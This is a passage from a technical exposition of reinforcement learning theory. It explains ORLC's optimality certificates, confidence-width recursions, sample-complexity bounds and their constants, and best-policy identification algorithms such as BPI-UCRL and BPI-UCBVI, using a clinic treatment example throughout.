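The upper bound has to cover untried policies too. ORLC does this by taking the best action at each state as it computes the bound. For the clinic, it computes 16 upper bounds and 16 lower bounds per patient, without listing the 256 policies. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) also has to account for untried policies in a related setting, where the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time.

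### How widths add up along the episode

Subtracting the two recursions gives the certificate in a form that is easier to read. The estimated reward cancels, and what remains is

Uₕ(s) − Lₕ(s) ≤ 2ψ + Ê[Uₕ₊₁ − Lₕ₊₁].

The interval at a state is at most twice the local confidence width plus the expected width of the interval at the next state. (The cut-offs can only make it narrower.)

Suppose that in some problem with 20 steps, ψ is 0.05 for the chosen action. With probability 0.9, the action leads to a familiar state where the interval has width 0.2, and with probability 0.1 to a rarely seen state where the interval has width 1.0. The width at the current state is at most

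2 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.38.

The rare state, which the agent will reach only one time in ten, contributes 0.10, as much as all the uncertainty about the current step. It adds another 2 × 0.1 × 1.0 / 20 = 0.01 through ψ, which contains 1/H of the expected width at the next state. So 0.11 of the 0.38 comes from a state that the next episode will probably not visit.

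The agent could bring this down by learning more about the rare state, but data on that state come in slowly. It could also choose an action that avoids the state, but an optimistic agent tends to choose actions that lead to it, because a wide interval usually has a high upper end.

The 0.1 is itself an estimate, and the rare state may come up more often. The certificate would still be valid, because ψ also has to cover errors in the transition probabilities. This matters most for a next state that the agent has never seen after taking the action. Its estimated probability is 0, so it adds nothing to Ê, and ψ alone has to account for it.

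Applying the inequality at each step in turn shows that the certificate is at most the sum of 2ψ over the episode, averaged over the paths the policy would take in the estimated model. This average weights each state-action pair by how often the policy is likely to visit it. Gaps in the data about states the policy avoids therefore don't affect the sum, but they can raise the upper bounds and so change which policy the agent picks.

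The factor 1/H in ψ limits how much the widths grow from step to step. Each step backwards multiplies the widths from later steps by up to 1 + 2/H, so the total factor over H steps stays below e² ≈ 7.4, however long the episode is. With a fixed fraction such as ½ in place of 1/H, the widths could double at every step.

### The data have already chosen the policy

The lower bound looks like a mirror image of the upper bound, but proving that it holds is harder because the agent chose its policy from the same data used to compute the bound.

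An ordinary confidence interval can mislead when the policy is chosen using the same data. If 100 policies each succeed half the time and each is tried in 100 episodes, the best-looking one will have an observed success rate of about 0.62. A 95% interval around that rate excludes the true value of 0.5 in more than nine cases out of ten, although the same interval would be reliable for a policy chosen before the trials.

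With two arms, the remedy was to give each arm its own share of δ, so that both intervals hold whichever arm the agent picks. An MDP has roughly A^(SH) policies. If each policy got its own share, the logarithm of this number, SH · ln A, would appear under the square root, and the interval widths would grow with √(SH).

Other standard tools don't help much. Many methods for judging a new policy from old data reweight past episodes by how likely the new policy was to take the same actions. According to Dann and colleagues, many of these methods need past policies that chose their actions partly at random, whereas most data-efficient learners are deterministic. Treating all the past episodes as if a single random policy had produced them would introduce a bias that the analyses of these methods do not account for, because that policy would depend on the data too.

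The difficult step in ORLC's recursion is bounding how far the estimated average of the next state's value can be from the true average. If the values are fixed numbers, this is the error of an ordinary sample mean, and φ(n) bounds it. But the lower bound depends on the values of the current policy, V^π, which change with the data.

One established remedy is to bound the error of the whole estimated distribution at once. The L1 distance between P̂ and the true probabilities P is the sum of the absolute errors over all next states. With high probability,

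‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≤ 2√S · φ(n),

and then the error in the average of *any* set of values between 0 and H is at most 2√S · H · φ(n). It no longer matters who chose the values or when. The √S arises because the proof has to cover every subset of next states, of which there are 2^S, and this adds a term proportional to S under the square root. Going from 10 states to 1,000 makes the widths 10 times as large. Since they shrink like 1/√n, the agent then needs about 100 times as many observations of each pair to get the same certificate.

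ORLC avoids most of this cost by comparing everything with V⋆, the optimal values. The agent doesn't know V⋆, but V⋆ is a property of the clinic and would be the same whatever the data had been. The error in the average of V^π splits into two parts:

(P̂ − P)V^π = (P̂ − P)V⋆ − (P̂ − P)(V⋆ − V^π).

The part with V⋆ is the error of an ordinary sample mean, so φ(n) covers it without a factor of √S. The part with V⋆ − V^π depends on the data, but it is small when the policy is nearly optimal. If V⋆ − V^π is at most 0.1 at every next state, errors in the transition probabilities are multiplied by at most 0.1.

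The agent can't observe V⋆ − V^π, but it has already computed something larger. At the next step,

L ≤ V^π ≤ V⋆ ≤ U,

so V⋆ − V^π is at most U − L. In the proof, this adds to both correction terms in ψ, the one with U − L and the one with φ(n)². The factor S has not disappeared, but it now multiplies φ(n)², which soon becomes small.

The argument can use the bounds to prove the bounds without being circular because those at step h rely only on those at step h + 1. After the last step, all four quantities are 0, so the chain of inequalities holds trivially. The proof then works backward one step at a time.

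When data are scarce, the L1 width is smaller because φ(n)² is not yet small and its constant is large. A refined version of ORLC computes three widths for the upper bound and four for the lower, including the one based on the L1 distance. It uses the smallest width for each bound, which is valid because all the statements behind these widths hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

The comparison with V⋆ works well only for a policy that is becoming optimal. Suppose the clinic wanted a lower bound for the treatment rule its doctors have always used. If that rule is far from optimal, V⋆ − V^π stays large however many patients arrive, so the correction never vanishes. The L1 bound would eventually be narrower. An ordinary bound for a fixed policy would be enough anyway, because nobody derived the doctors' rule from these data.

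A newer technique addresses the dependence directly. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that draws N samples of every state–action pair from a simulator, estimates an MDP from them, and computes the best policy for that estimated MDP. They first give an argument that relies on the fixed V⋆, and note that carrying it out in full may require N to grow at least polynomially with the number of states. They then replace it with a "leave-one-out" analysis.

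For each state s, this analysis constructs a modified copy of the estimated MDP in which an agent that enters s stays there and collects a constant reward. The copy doesn't use the samples from s, so its optimal values are independent of them, and ordinary bounds apply. With the right constant reward, the copy has the same optimal values as the estimated MDP. That constant does depend on the samples from s, but it is a single number, so a grid of N + 1 candidates can approximate it closely enough. The required N grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

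This theorem doesn't replace ORLC's recursion, because its error bound depends on N and the size of the problem through unspecified constants, so the agent could not announce it as a certificate. It also assumes a simulator, so the agent doesn't need to explore. But the result suggests that the S · φ(n)² term comes partly from the method of proof.

### What the lower bound does for exploration

An agent that doesn't report certificates can still benefit from computing the lower bound. In the upper bound, ψ is called the exploration bonus because it makes the agent try unfamiliar actions. If the bonus is larger than necessary, the agent wastes episodes on actions it could already have ruled out.

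The dependence on the policy doesn't complicate the upper bound, since Q⋆ involves only V⋆. But the best available bonus depends on how much V⋆ varies between the possible next states, and the agent doesn't know V⋆. It can use the variation of U instead if it adds a correction for the difference between U and V⋆, which it also can't observe.

One version of UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm from 2017 presented in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), uses this kind of bonus. According to Dann and colleagues, it bounds the correction through an intricate analysis of its own regret, which requires further high-probability bounds and adds a term to its regret guarantee. ORLC uses U − L instead. If the upper and lower bounds for the next state are 2.0 and 1.9, then U exceeds V⋆ there by at most 0.1, which the agent can compute from its own tables.

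So the certificate and the exploration bonus improve each other. A narrow interval at the next step allows a smaller bonus at the current step, which keeps its interval narrow too. In simulations on small MDPs, Dann and colleagues found that ORLC learned faster than earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees.

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, made the same discovery with a different aim. Their algorithm, EULER, also computes upper and lower values by backward recursion. Its bonus consists of a term for the variation of the upper values and a correction of roughly

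‖U − L‖ / √n,

where ‖U − L‖ is the root of the average squared difference over next states. They show that the standard deviation of U differs from that of V⋆ by at most ‖U − L‖. As the two bounds approach each other, the bonus comes to depend on the true variation of V⋆, and the agent automatically explores less in problems where chance plays a small role. It need not know beforehand that the problem is of this kind.

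The agreement between the two papers is good evidence that the idea works, though they are not fully independent, since Brunskill is an author of both. Their bonuses take different forms, and much of the analysis differs. EULER does not issue certificates. Zanette and Brunskill define L as a lower bound on the *optimal* value, which is all the bonus requires. A certificate needs a lower bound on the value of the policy the agent is about to play, which can be much lower than the optimal value.

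*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies an agent with several reward functions, uses the term "cumulative certificates" for sums of differences, each an optimistic evaluation minus a conservative one. Its proof allows a single difference to be negative and relies on a condition that holds on average. This is enough to bound the total, but a user could not treat any one difference as a bound on the next episode.

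### When patients differ

ORLC-SI, Dann and colleagues' algorithm for problems with contexts, uses the same backward recursion with different estimates. It assumes that the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of x, a list of numbers representing the patient's record, and fits these functions by least squares. It then evaluates them at the current patient's x to get an estimated MDP for that patient alone.

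A simple count can no longer measure how much the agent knows, because 1,000 young patients are of little help with an old one. ORLC-SI keeps, for each state and action, a matrix N that sums up the records of all the patients on whom it has tried the action in that state. Its confidence width is proportional to

√(xᵀN⁻¹x).

This expression is small if x resembles many earlier records and large if x points in a direction that the data hardly cover. In the special case where every patient has the same one-number record, x = 1, it reduces to the familiar dependence on the number of observations, 1/√(n + λ), where λ is a small constant that stabilises the fit.

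With this width, the agent can give a small certificate for a typical patient and a large one for an unusual patient an hour later, without changing what it has learned. But the width is looser than ORLC's because it multiplies the expression above by the *sum* of the upper values over all states, so it grows quickly with S, and because it doesn't use the difference between upper and lower bounds. Dann and colleagues leave open whether that difference could also tighten the bounds for problems with contexts.

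## How quickly do certificates shrink, and how loose are they?

ORLC satisfies the stronger, mistake version of the IPOC requirement. Dann and colleagues prove that, for all ε at once, the number of episodes in which it announces a certificate above ε is at most

Õ(SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε).

Õ omits constant factors and powers of logarithms, including a factor of ln(1/δ). The matching lower bound is Ω(SAH²/ε²), where Ω also omits a constant factor. For any algorithm, there is some problem of this size on which about that many episodes have a gap above ε. A valid certificate is never smaller than the gap, so the lower bound applies to certificates too.

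### What each factor stands for

SA is the number of state-action pairs, each of which the agent may have to learn about separately. The factor 1/ε² is typical of estimates made by averaging, where halving the error takes four times as much data.

The factor H² comes from the variance of an episode's total reward, which is at most H² because the total lies between 0 and H. The uncertainty at each step depends on how much the value of the next state varies, and these variances add up over an episode to at most the variance of the total. If each of the H steps could contribute H² by itself, the sum would be H³ and the leading term would be SAH³/ε².

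The second term has an extra factor of S because the agent doesn't know which of the S states will follow an action. In the proof, the second term comes from the φ(n)² correction in the confidence width and from the episodes in which the policy has a real chance of reaching a pair that the agent has hardly tried. This term grows only like 1/ε, so the first term is larger for small enough ε. ORLC's bound then matches the lower bound up to logarithms, which is what "optimal up to lower-order terms" means.

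### How small ε has to be

For a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, and certificates of 0.5 (a tenth of the largest possible gap), the leading term is 1,000/0.25 = 4,000 episodes and the lower-order term is 50,000/0.5 = 100,000. (A version in the paper's appendix replaces one factor of H with the smaller of A and H, which reduces the lower-order term to 80,000.) The two terms are equal at ε = 1/(SH) = 0.02, so the leading term is larger only for certificates below 0.4% of the largest possible gap.

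The earlier algorithms UBEV and UCFH do not output certificates. UBEV, the Uniform-PAC algorithm of 2017, has a bound of SAH⁴/ε² + S²AH³/ε. UCFH, which Dann and Brunskill published in 2015, has a PAC bound of S²AH²/ε², but its user must choose ε beforehand.

| Bound, without constants and logarithms | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| UCFH (2015) | 40,000 | 100 million |
| UBEV (2017) | 200,000 | 255 million |
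| ORLC (2019) | 104,000 | 15 million |
| Lower bound | 4,000 | 10 million |

At ε = 0.01, ORLC's bound is close to the best possible and far smaller than the others. At ε = 0.5, it is 26 times the lower bound, and UCFH, the oldest algorithm, has the smallest bound of the three. UCFH wouldn't necessarily learn faster, since the bounds omit constants and logarithms that differ between algorithms. Still, an algorithm described as "optimal" may not have the smallest bound at the accuracy a clinic might ask for. Some of ORLC's advantage over UBEV also comes from assuming that the dynamics are the same at every step, which makes the problem easier. UBEV allows them to differ.

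ORLC's regret bound after T episodes is √(SAH²T) + S²AH³, and its leading term again matches the lower bound. UCBVI-BF, the 2017 algorithm whose exploration bonus ORLC simplifies, has a bound of √(SAH²T) + √(H³T) + S²AH². When H is larger than SA, the middle term exceeds the first and the bound no longer matches the lower bound, but the last term is smaller than ORLC's by a factor of H. In the example, ORLC's leading term becomes as large as its last term only after S³AH⁴ = 2.5 million episodes.

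ORLC-SI, the algorithm for problems with contexts, has a weaker guarantee. On a problem without contexts, its bound on the sum of the certificates is of order √(S³AH⁴T), which is SH times ORLC's leading term, or 50 times in the example. In some problems, its certificates also exceed any threshold below 1 infinitely often. Dann and colleagues prove this with a problem in which two kinds of patient, say young and old, arrive alternately, and a different drug is better for each kind. As in the older low-regret algorithms, the confidence width contains a logarithm that keeps growing while an action goes untried. As old patients keep taking the drug that is better for them, its width for young patients slowly grows, until the agent tries it on a young patient again.

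### The constants

The rates describe how certificates shrink eventually. For the numbers an agent would announce, the constants matter more. The confidence width ψ of the simplified ORLC contains the term 45SH²φ(n)², where n is the number of visits to a state-action pair. For the same example with δ = 0.05,

φ(n)² ≈ (0.52/n) · (1.4 ln ln n + 12.7),

and 45SH² = 11,250. The term therefore exceeds H = 5 until n reaches about 18,600. There are 40 pairs and an episode supplies five visits, so if the agent spread its visits evenly, this would take about 149,000 episodes.

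Even that figure is too optimistic for the simplified algorithm, because the correction ψ is equally large at the last step, where only one reward between 0 and 1 remains. As long as ψ is at least 1 for every pair, the cut-offs make the interval [0, 1] at the last step, [0, 2] at the one before it, and so on back to [0, 5] at the start. At the last step, ψ falls below 1 only for a pair with about 95,000 visits. The agent therefore can't give a certificate below 5 in its first 19,000 episodes, even if it spends every step on a single pair. With evenly spread visits, getting below 5 would take about 760,000 episodes.

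Dann and colleagues call these widths "slightly loose" and say that they chose them to simplify the presentation. The simplest width in the refined version of ORLC, for the upper bound at step h, is

(H − h + 1) · φ(n),

and for the lower bound

(2√S · (H − h) + 1) · φ(n).

Neither width contains the large correction. At the last step, both equal φ(n), which drops below 1 after eight visits instead of 95,000. At the first step, the lower width is the larger one, at about 26φ(n), and it falls below 5 after about 217 visits.

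The refined version has another width for the lower bound, which depends on the gap between the upper and lower values at the next step. Working backwards through the five steps with this width gives a bound on the whole certificate, assuming every pair has the same number of visits and the transition probabilities are as unfavourable as possible.

| Same example, equal visits to all pairs | Simplified widths | Refined widths |
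|---|---|---|
| Certificate at 18,600 visits per pair | 5 (vacuous) | at most 0.78 |
| Visits per pair for a certificate of 0.5 | about 4.5 million | at most 39,000 |

The figure of 4.5 million ignores the variance term, which would raise it, and the cut-offs, which could lower it. The two versions have the same proven rate, but one needs over a hundred times as much data as the other. Even the smaller requirement of 39,000 visits per pair is about 315,000 episodes if the visits are evenly spread. The refined version's variance-based widths could lower this number in a problem with little randomness, but a clinic with five visits per patient would still be unlikely to get a useful certificate from ORLC.

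The constants in the proof are much worse. To derive the rate, Dann and colleagues bound the certificate by an expression that contains the term 336SH²φ(n)², multiplied by e⁶ ≈ 403. In the example, this product alone exceeds 5 until every pair has nearly 300 million visits. The agent computes its certificate from its own tables, not from this bound, so the certificate can be far smaller than the theorem guarantees.

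### Faster algorithms since 2019

Later work has removed the lower-order term for tabular problems, at least from the formula. Most of this work allows the dynamics to differ from step to step, so the agent must learn H models instead of one and the lower bound rises to SAH³/ε². In this setting, ORLC's bound becomes SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε, or 20,000 + 500,000 episodes in the example.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a modified version of the MVP algorithm needs only about SAH³/ε² episodes for every ε. They describe this as eliminating the burn-in, the number of episodes before an algorithm's guarantee reaches the optimal rate. Chen and colleagues warn that UCBVI's burn-in, of order S³AH³, can be prohibitive in practice. In the example, this burn-in is 500,000 episodes.

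But the logarithms that the formula leaves out are large. Written in full, the new regret bound is the smaller of HT, which holds for any agent, and

√(SAH³T · ln⁵(SAHT/δ)),

up to a constant. With that constant set to 1, the second expression becomes smaller than HT only after about 5.5 billion episodes in the example. The result is a real advance in how the bound scales with S and H. It just gives no useful number for a problem of this size.

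MVP doesn't output certificates, because although its optimism gives it an upper bound on the optimal return, it doesn't compute a lower bound on the return of the policy it plays. One could add a lower bound, as ORLC does, with little extra computation. MVP's regret proof doesn't establish how fast the resulting interval would shrink, because the policy depends on the data and the proof doesn't have to bound the policy's return from below with observable quantities. None of these works settles whether certificates can shrink at the optimal rate without a burn-in.

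The newest algorithms are harder to turn into certificates. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) also remove the logarithms, using a smaller exploration bonus to bound the expected regret by a constant times √(SAH³T) for large enough T. Earlier bonuses keep a logarithmic factor of about ln(T/δ) so that, with high probability, the estimated values are above the optimal ones at every step of every episode. In the new bonus, the logarithm shrinks as visits accumulate, so estimates may fall below the optimum. Zamir and colleagues show that this happens rarely enough, and by small enough amounts, to keep the expected total regret small. But an optimality certificate needs an upper bound on the optimal return that holds in every episode, which these estimates can't provide.

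Their constants, which they did not try to optimise, are also large. The part of the bonus that matters early on has a factor of 4,096, compared with 45 × 0.52 ≈ 23 in the simplified ORLC.

Posterior sampling draws a random model from a probability distribution over possible models and plays the best policy for that model. It does not use an upper bound. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the method's regret also has the optimal leading term, up to logarithmic factors. However, the theorem averages regret over problems drawn from a prior distribution, and a lower-order term of about S²AH² remains.

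Research on regret since 2019 has moved somewhat away from what certificates need. Occasional underestimates do little harm when an agent is judged by its total regret, but each one could make a certificate given to a supervisor false.

### Why a valid certificate has to be loose

Better constants can't make certificates tight, because a certificate has to cover the gap in every environment that the data leave open.

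Suppose patients come for a single visit, and the clinic knows from long experience that drug A works for 55% of them. The agent has tried drug B on 40 patients and is about to prescribe A. Compare two possible clinics that differ only in drug B:

- In the first, B works for 50% of patients. A is the better drug, and the gap is 0.
- In the second, B works for 60%. The gap is 0.05.

In the first clinic, there is a 56% chance that B works for 20 or fewer of the 40 patients. In the second, the chance is 13%. If the agent announced a certificate below 0.05 whenever it saw such a result, it would make a false statement in 13% of runs in the second clinic, which is more than δ = 0.05 allows. It can announce one only after 18 or fewer successes, which happen in 3.9% of runs in the second clinic. But they happen in only 32% of runs in the first clinic, so in about two-thirds of runs there the agent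 must announce a certificate of at least 0.05 for a policy that is already optimal. No other calculation avoids this, because low counts are the strongest evidence against the second clinic.

To tell two such clinics apart, the agent needs a number of trials proportional to ln(1/δ)/d², where d is the difference it has to detect. This is the source of the 1/ε² in the lower bound. The factor SA appears because any of the state-action pairs could be the one with the slightly better action.

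The example also shows how much of the looseness is unavoidable. After 20 successes in 40 trials, an exact 95% upper limit for B is about 0.64, which would make the certificate for A about 0.09, but this limit is valid for only one look at the data. Hoeffding's inequality, also applied for one look, gives a certificate of 0.14. The time-uniform width w(40) from the two-armed bandit gives 0.33, mostly because it has to hold after every patient and for both drugs. A sharper time-uniform bound would lower this somewhat, but not to 0.09 if the agent announces a certificate before every episode.

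ORLC's bounds are also loose for an avoidable reason. It computes the upper end of its interval as if the uncertain facts were as favourable as the data allow, and the lower end as if they were as unfavourable as the data allow, but no single environment is both. The extreme case is a clinic that stocks only drug A. Every policy is optimal there, so the gap is known to be 0 without any data. ORLC would still output the width of A's interval, because the IPOC definition requires the optimality certificate to be at least as wide as the return certificate. Dann and colleagues adopted that condition for convenience of notation. A method that compared policies within each plausible environment could output smaller bounds, though it would probably need much more computation.

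All this means that an agent will usually have found a good policy long before it can certify it.

### What the simulations found

Dann and colleagues ran ORLC on a 100-armed bandit to see whether certificates react to exploration when there is no context to explain a change in performance. Each arm had a mean reward of 0 with probability 0.85 and otherwise a mean drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent mostly played a good arm but occasionally returned to a worse one, less often as time went on. The plotted certificates rose when performance dropped in this way. An alarm that only measures how familiar the current context is, such as the current patient, would have missed all of these drops.

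The rises follow almost directly from optimism, for the same reason that the certificate jumped in the two-armed example. When the agent switches, both arms have the same upper end, so the one with the lower average has the wider interval. If the intervals are symmetric, the certificate changes by twice the difference between the averages. (For arms that pay nothing, the cut-off at 0 makes the change smaller.)

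So the experiment illustrates a predictable mechanism. It also suggests when that mechanism will be misleading. An arm whose average is low only by chance also has a wide interval, and the certificate will rise when the agent returns to that arm, even if it is the best one.

The second experiment measured how fast ORLC learns. The problems had 20 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 10 or 50, with random transition probabilities and rewards drawn as for the arms. Dann and colleagues compared ORLC, with the refined widths, against UBCVI-BF and a version of UBEV they had adapted to dynamics that stay the same at every step. At horizon 10, ORLC reached the optimal policy much sooner than either, and at horizon 50 its lead was larger. Each published curve shows one run, which the researchers call representative, and they report consistent results across runs and random problems.

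ORLC's better rate is very unlikely to explain its lead. Both horizons, 10 and 50, are below the number of state-action pairs (SA = 80), and in that range UCBVI-BF's leading term is also optimal. Moreover, the leading term of ORLC's regret bound would exceed the other terms only after about 320 million episodes at horizon 10 and 200 billion at horizon 50. Dann and colleagues attribute the lead to ORLC's tighter exploration bonuses, which seems right. If so, part of the lead may be due to loose constants in UCBVI-BF. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) re-derived UCBVI's bonuses without changing the structure of the algorithm. This shrank the main part of the bonus in the version compared with ORLC by a factor of √2, and the paper reports that regret in simulations improved by a factor of 1.87.

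Small simulations like these can check that an algorithm runs, that its certificates respond to exploration, and that tighter widths speed up learning. They also allow comparison with the true gap, but they provide much weaker evidence of validity. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of runs contain a false certificate would take 59 complete runs without a failure (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05), and the result would apply only to the simulated problem. A guarantee for all problems of a given size must come from the proof. Random problems also don't test the worst case, because they rarely contain the nearly identical alternatives that make certificates shrink slowly. The comparison on random problems plotted rewards, not certificates, so it shows how quickly ORLC found a good policy but not how long it took to certify one.

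## When can learning stop because the policy is certified good enough?

Some users, such as a company that trains an agent in a simulator or a clinic that tests treatments before settling on one, want to stop training once they have a good enough policy. When the certificate for some policy is at most ε, they can stop and keep that policy.

### Sampling, stopping and recommending

Researchers call this problem best policy identification. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, trace it to work by Claude-Nicolas Fiechter in 1994. An algorithm for it has a sampling rule that picks the next policy to play, a stopping rule, and a recommendation rule that picks the policy to return. The algorithm is correct if the recommended policy's gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its sample complexity is the number of episodes before it stops, and each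 episode counts equally whether its reward is high or low.

An algorithm can also run for a number of episodes fixed in advance, without a stopping rule. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two drugs, and each patient gets a single prescription, which either works or doesn't. The clinic wants to pick a drug whose success rate is within ε = 0.01 of the best, with probability at least 0.95 (δ = 0.05). The fixed number of patients must be large enough even if the two success rates differ by only slightly more than 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 30,000 patients per drug are enough.

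With a stopping rule, the clinic can alternate between the drugs and recompute both intervals after every patient, using the time-uniform width w(n) from the two-armed bandit. It recommends the drug with the higher lower bound. The certificate is the other drug's upper bound minus the recommended drug's lower bound, or 0 if the difference is negative. The table gives the total number of patients when the observed success rates equal the true ones.

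| | A works for 50%, B for 80% | Both work for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Number fixed in advance | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Stopping rule | 667 | 1.24 million |

The stopping rule needs almost 99% fewer patients when one drug is clearly better, but about 20 times as many when the drugs are equally good. It needs the extra patients because its intervals have to hold after every patient. A tighter width than w(n) would lower both figures in the bottom row.

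Another option is to run a low-regret learner for a fixed number of episodes and recommend one of its past policies at random. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, explain why this takes so long. The chance that a randomly picked policy has a gap above ε is at most the average gap divided by ε, so the average gap has to fall to εδ. Since the average gap shrinks like 1/√T, the number of episodes T grows like 1/(ε²δ²). At δ = 0.05, 1/δ² is 400, whereas ln(1/δ), the factor in the best identification algorithms, is 3. (Kaufmann and colleagues mention a different conversion that reduces the factor to about ln²(1/δ).)

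### Stopping when the optimal return is known to within ε

Kaufmann and colleagues proposed an algorithm called BPI-UCRL, which computes an upper and a lower bound on the optimal return. For each action in each state and at each step, it considers every set of transition probabilities P′ that satisfies

KL(P̂ ‖ P′) ≤ β(n)/n, where β(n) = ln(2SAH/δ) + (S − 1) · ln(e(1 + n/(S − 1))).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimated probabilities P̂ are from P′, and n is the number of visits to the pair at that step. In the four-visit blood-pressure clinic, if 50 out-of-range patients received drug B at their third visit and 30 of them were in range at the fourth, any success probability from 0.28 to 0.87 satisfies the condition.

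The algorithm works backwards through the episode. It uses the most favourable allowed probabilities for the upper bound and the least favourable for the lower bound, and takes the best action in each state separately for each bound. At the start state, this gives U and L. The three rules are then:

- **Sampling:** play the policy that takes the action with the highest upper bound in each state.
- **Stopping:** stop when U − L ≤ ε.
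- **Recommendation:** hand over the policy that takes the action with the highest lower bound in each state.

When the algorithm stops, L is at least U − ε. If the bounds hold, the recommended policy's return is at least L and the optimal return is at most U, so the recommended policy's return is within ε of optimal. Unlike ORLC, which certifies the policy it plays, BPI-UCRL certifies the policy it recommends. In the two-armed example, the certificate was 0.304 for arm A, the recommended arm, and 0.522 for arm B, which the optimistic learner would have played.

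Kaufmann and colleagues write that Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour proposed a similar method in 2006, for problems without episodes where later rewards count for less. Their method also recommends the policy with the highest lower bounds, but it stops only when the interval is narrow in *every* state, for every action it has not yet ruled out. If only one patient in 10,000 ever develops a certain condition, the agent must continue until it has seen enough of these patients, even though treating them badly would lower the return by at most H/10,000. BPI-UCRL only needs a narrow interval at the start state, where rare conditions count in proportion to how often they occur. Kaufmann and colleagues could therefore prove an upper bound on the time BPI-UCRL takes to stop, which the 2006 paper did not do for its online method.

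With high probability, BPI-UCRL stops after a number of episodes of order

SAH⁴ · (ln(1/δ) + S) / ε²,

apart from logarithms. RF-UCRL, another algorithm from the same paper, has the same proven rate, although it ignores rewards and explores until it could find a near-optimal policy for any reward function. The two behaved very differently in a simulation with a chain of 31 states and a single reward at one end. BPI-UCRL concentrated on the part of the chain near the reward and stopped much sooner.

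### Bounding the gap of the current policy

BPI-UCBVI, the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues, has a better rate. It plays an optimistic policy, as BPI-UCRL does, but its exploration bonuses depend on the variance of the next state's value. To decide when to stop, it computes a bound G on the gap of the policy it is about to play. After the last step G is 0, and at each earlier step

Gₕ(s) = 6σ · √(β⋆(n)/n) + 36H² · β(n)/n + (1 + 3/H) · Ê[Gₕ₊₁],

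with anything above H cut off. Here n counts the visits at step h to state s and the action that the policy takes there, σ is the standard deviation of the upper bound at the next state, and Ê again averages over next states with the estimated probabilities. The two logarithmic factors are

β⋆(n) = ln(3SAH/δ) + ln(8e(n + 1)),

β(n) = ln(3SAH/δ) + S · ln(8e(n + 1)).

The algorithm stops when G at the start state is at most ε, and recommends the policy it would have played next.

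The bound resembles ORLC's, and Ménard and colleagues note the similarity. The number of states S appears only in β, and so only in the term that shrinks like 1/n. In BPI-UCRL, S is inside the square root, where it affects the leading term. As in ORLC, using the variance saves a factor of H. For ε up to 1/S², BPI-UCBVI therefore stops after about

SAH³ · ln(1/δ) / ε²

episodes, again apart from logarithms. This matches the lower bound for problems whose dynamics differ from step to step.

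The constants matter as much here as they did for ORLC. In the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and δ = 0.05, the term with 36H² alone keeps G at its maximum of 5 for the first 487,000 episodes, even if the agent follows the same path every time. At ε = 0.5, the two algorithms compare as follows if the agent visits all pairs equally often at each step.

| | BPI-UCRL | BPI-UCBVI |
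|---|---|---|
| Proven rate, without logarithms in S, A, H and 1/ε | SAH⁴(ln(1/δ) + S)/ε² | SAH³ ln(1/δ)/ε², for ε ≤ 1/S² |
| Visits per pair and step before stopping at ε = 0.5 | at most 80,000 | at least 5.6 million |

So the algorithm with the better rate needs at least 70 times as much data at this accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only ε ≤ 0.01 for 10 states. The better rate reduces the data needed when the problem has many states and long episodes and the user wants a very small gap.

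The example also shows that the theorem's limit is too large to be a practical choice for a fixed number of episodes. Written in full, the limit contains the factor 5,904 · e²⁶, and at ε = 0.01 it comes to about 10²⁷ episodes. The stopping rule doesn't use this figure. The agent stops when its own G is small enough, and the theorem only ensures that this happens eventually.

### Earning reward or settling the comparison

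BPI-UCRL and BPI-UCBVI gather data with policies designed for low regret, which favour actions that look good. A clinic may need more data on the action that looks bad.

In the clinic with one prescription per patient, suppose again that A works for 50% of patients and B for 80%. Alternating between the drugs certifies B after 667 patients. About half of them receive A, so about 100 fewer treatments succeed than if everyone had received B. An optimistic learner gives A only when A's upper bound is above B's. After about 70 patients on A, the upper bounds are nearly level, and almost everyone gets B from then on. This loses only 21 successes. But A's upper bound stays close to B's upper bound, so it remains above B's *lower* bound until B's interval is extremely narrow. The certificate for B falls to 0.01 only after about 621,000 patients.

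Most patients would probably prefer the optimistic learner, which harms fewer of them, but it takes much longer to prove that B is the right choice.

When a task has several steps, the agent's actions also determine which states it sees, which can make the conflict worse. Suppose the best first drug causes a complication in 1% of patients, which doctors can treat in two ways. If comparing the treatments takes 1,000 patients with the complication, an agent that always prescribes the best first drug needs about 100,000 patients. If another drug causes the complication in everyone, an agent that prescribes it needs only 1,000. Prescribing that drug to learn faster would be unethical in a clinic but reasonable in a simulator. It is also unnecessary if ε is larger than the harm from choosing the wrong treatment for 1% of patients.

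Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and colleagues studied this conflict in *Beyond No Regret* (2022). *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) summarises the result: no algorithm that relies on optimism, or more generally has low regret, can identify a near-optimal policy as fast as possible in every MDP. In one environment from *Beyond No Regret*, the best first action rarely leads to a particular set of states, while each inferior action always leads to one of them. An agent that always takes the best-looking action reaches some of these states with a probability exponentially small in the number of states.

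The 2022 paper's own algorithm, MOCA, chooses its exploration policies for the data they bring in and eliminates actions as it goes. The main term in its sample complexity is ln(1/δ) times a quantity of order

H² · Σₕ min over ρ of max over (s,a) of 1 / (max(ε, Δₕ(s,a))² · wₕ(s,a)),

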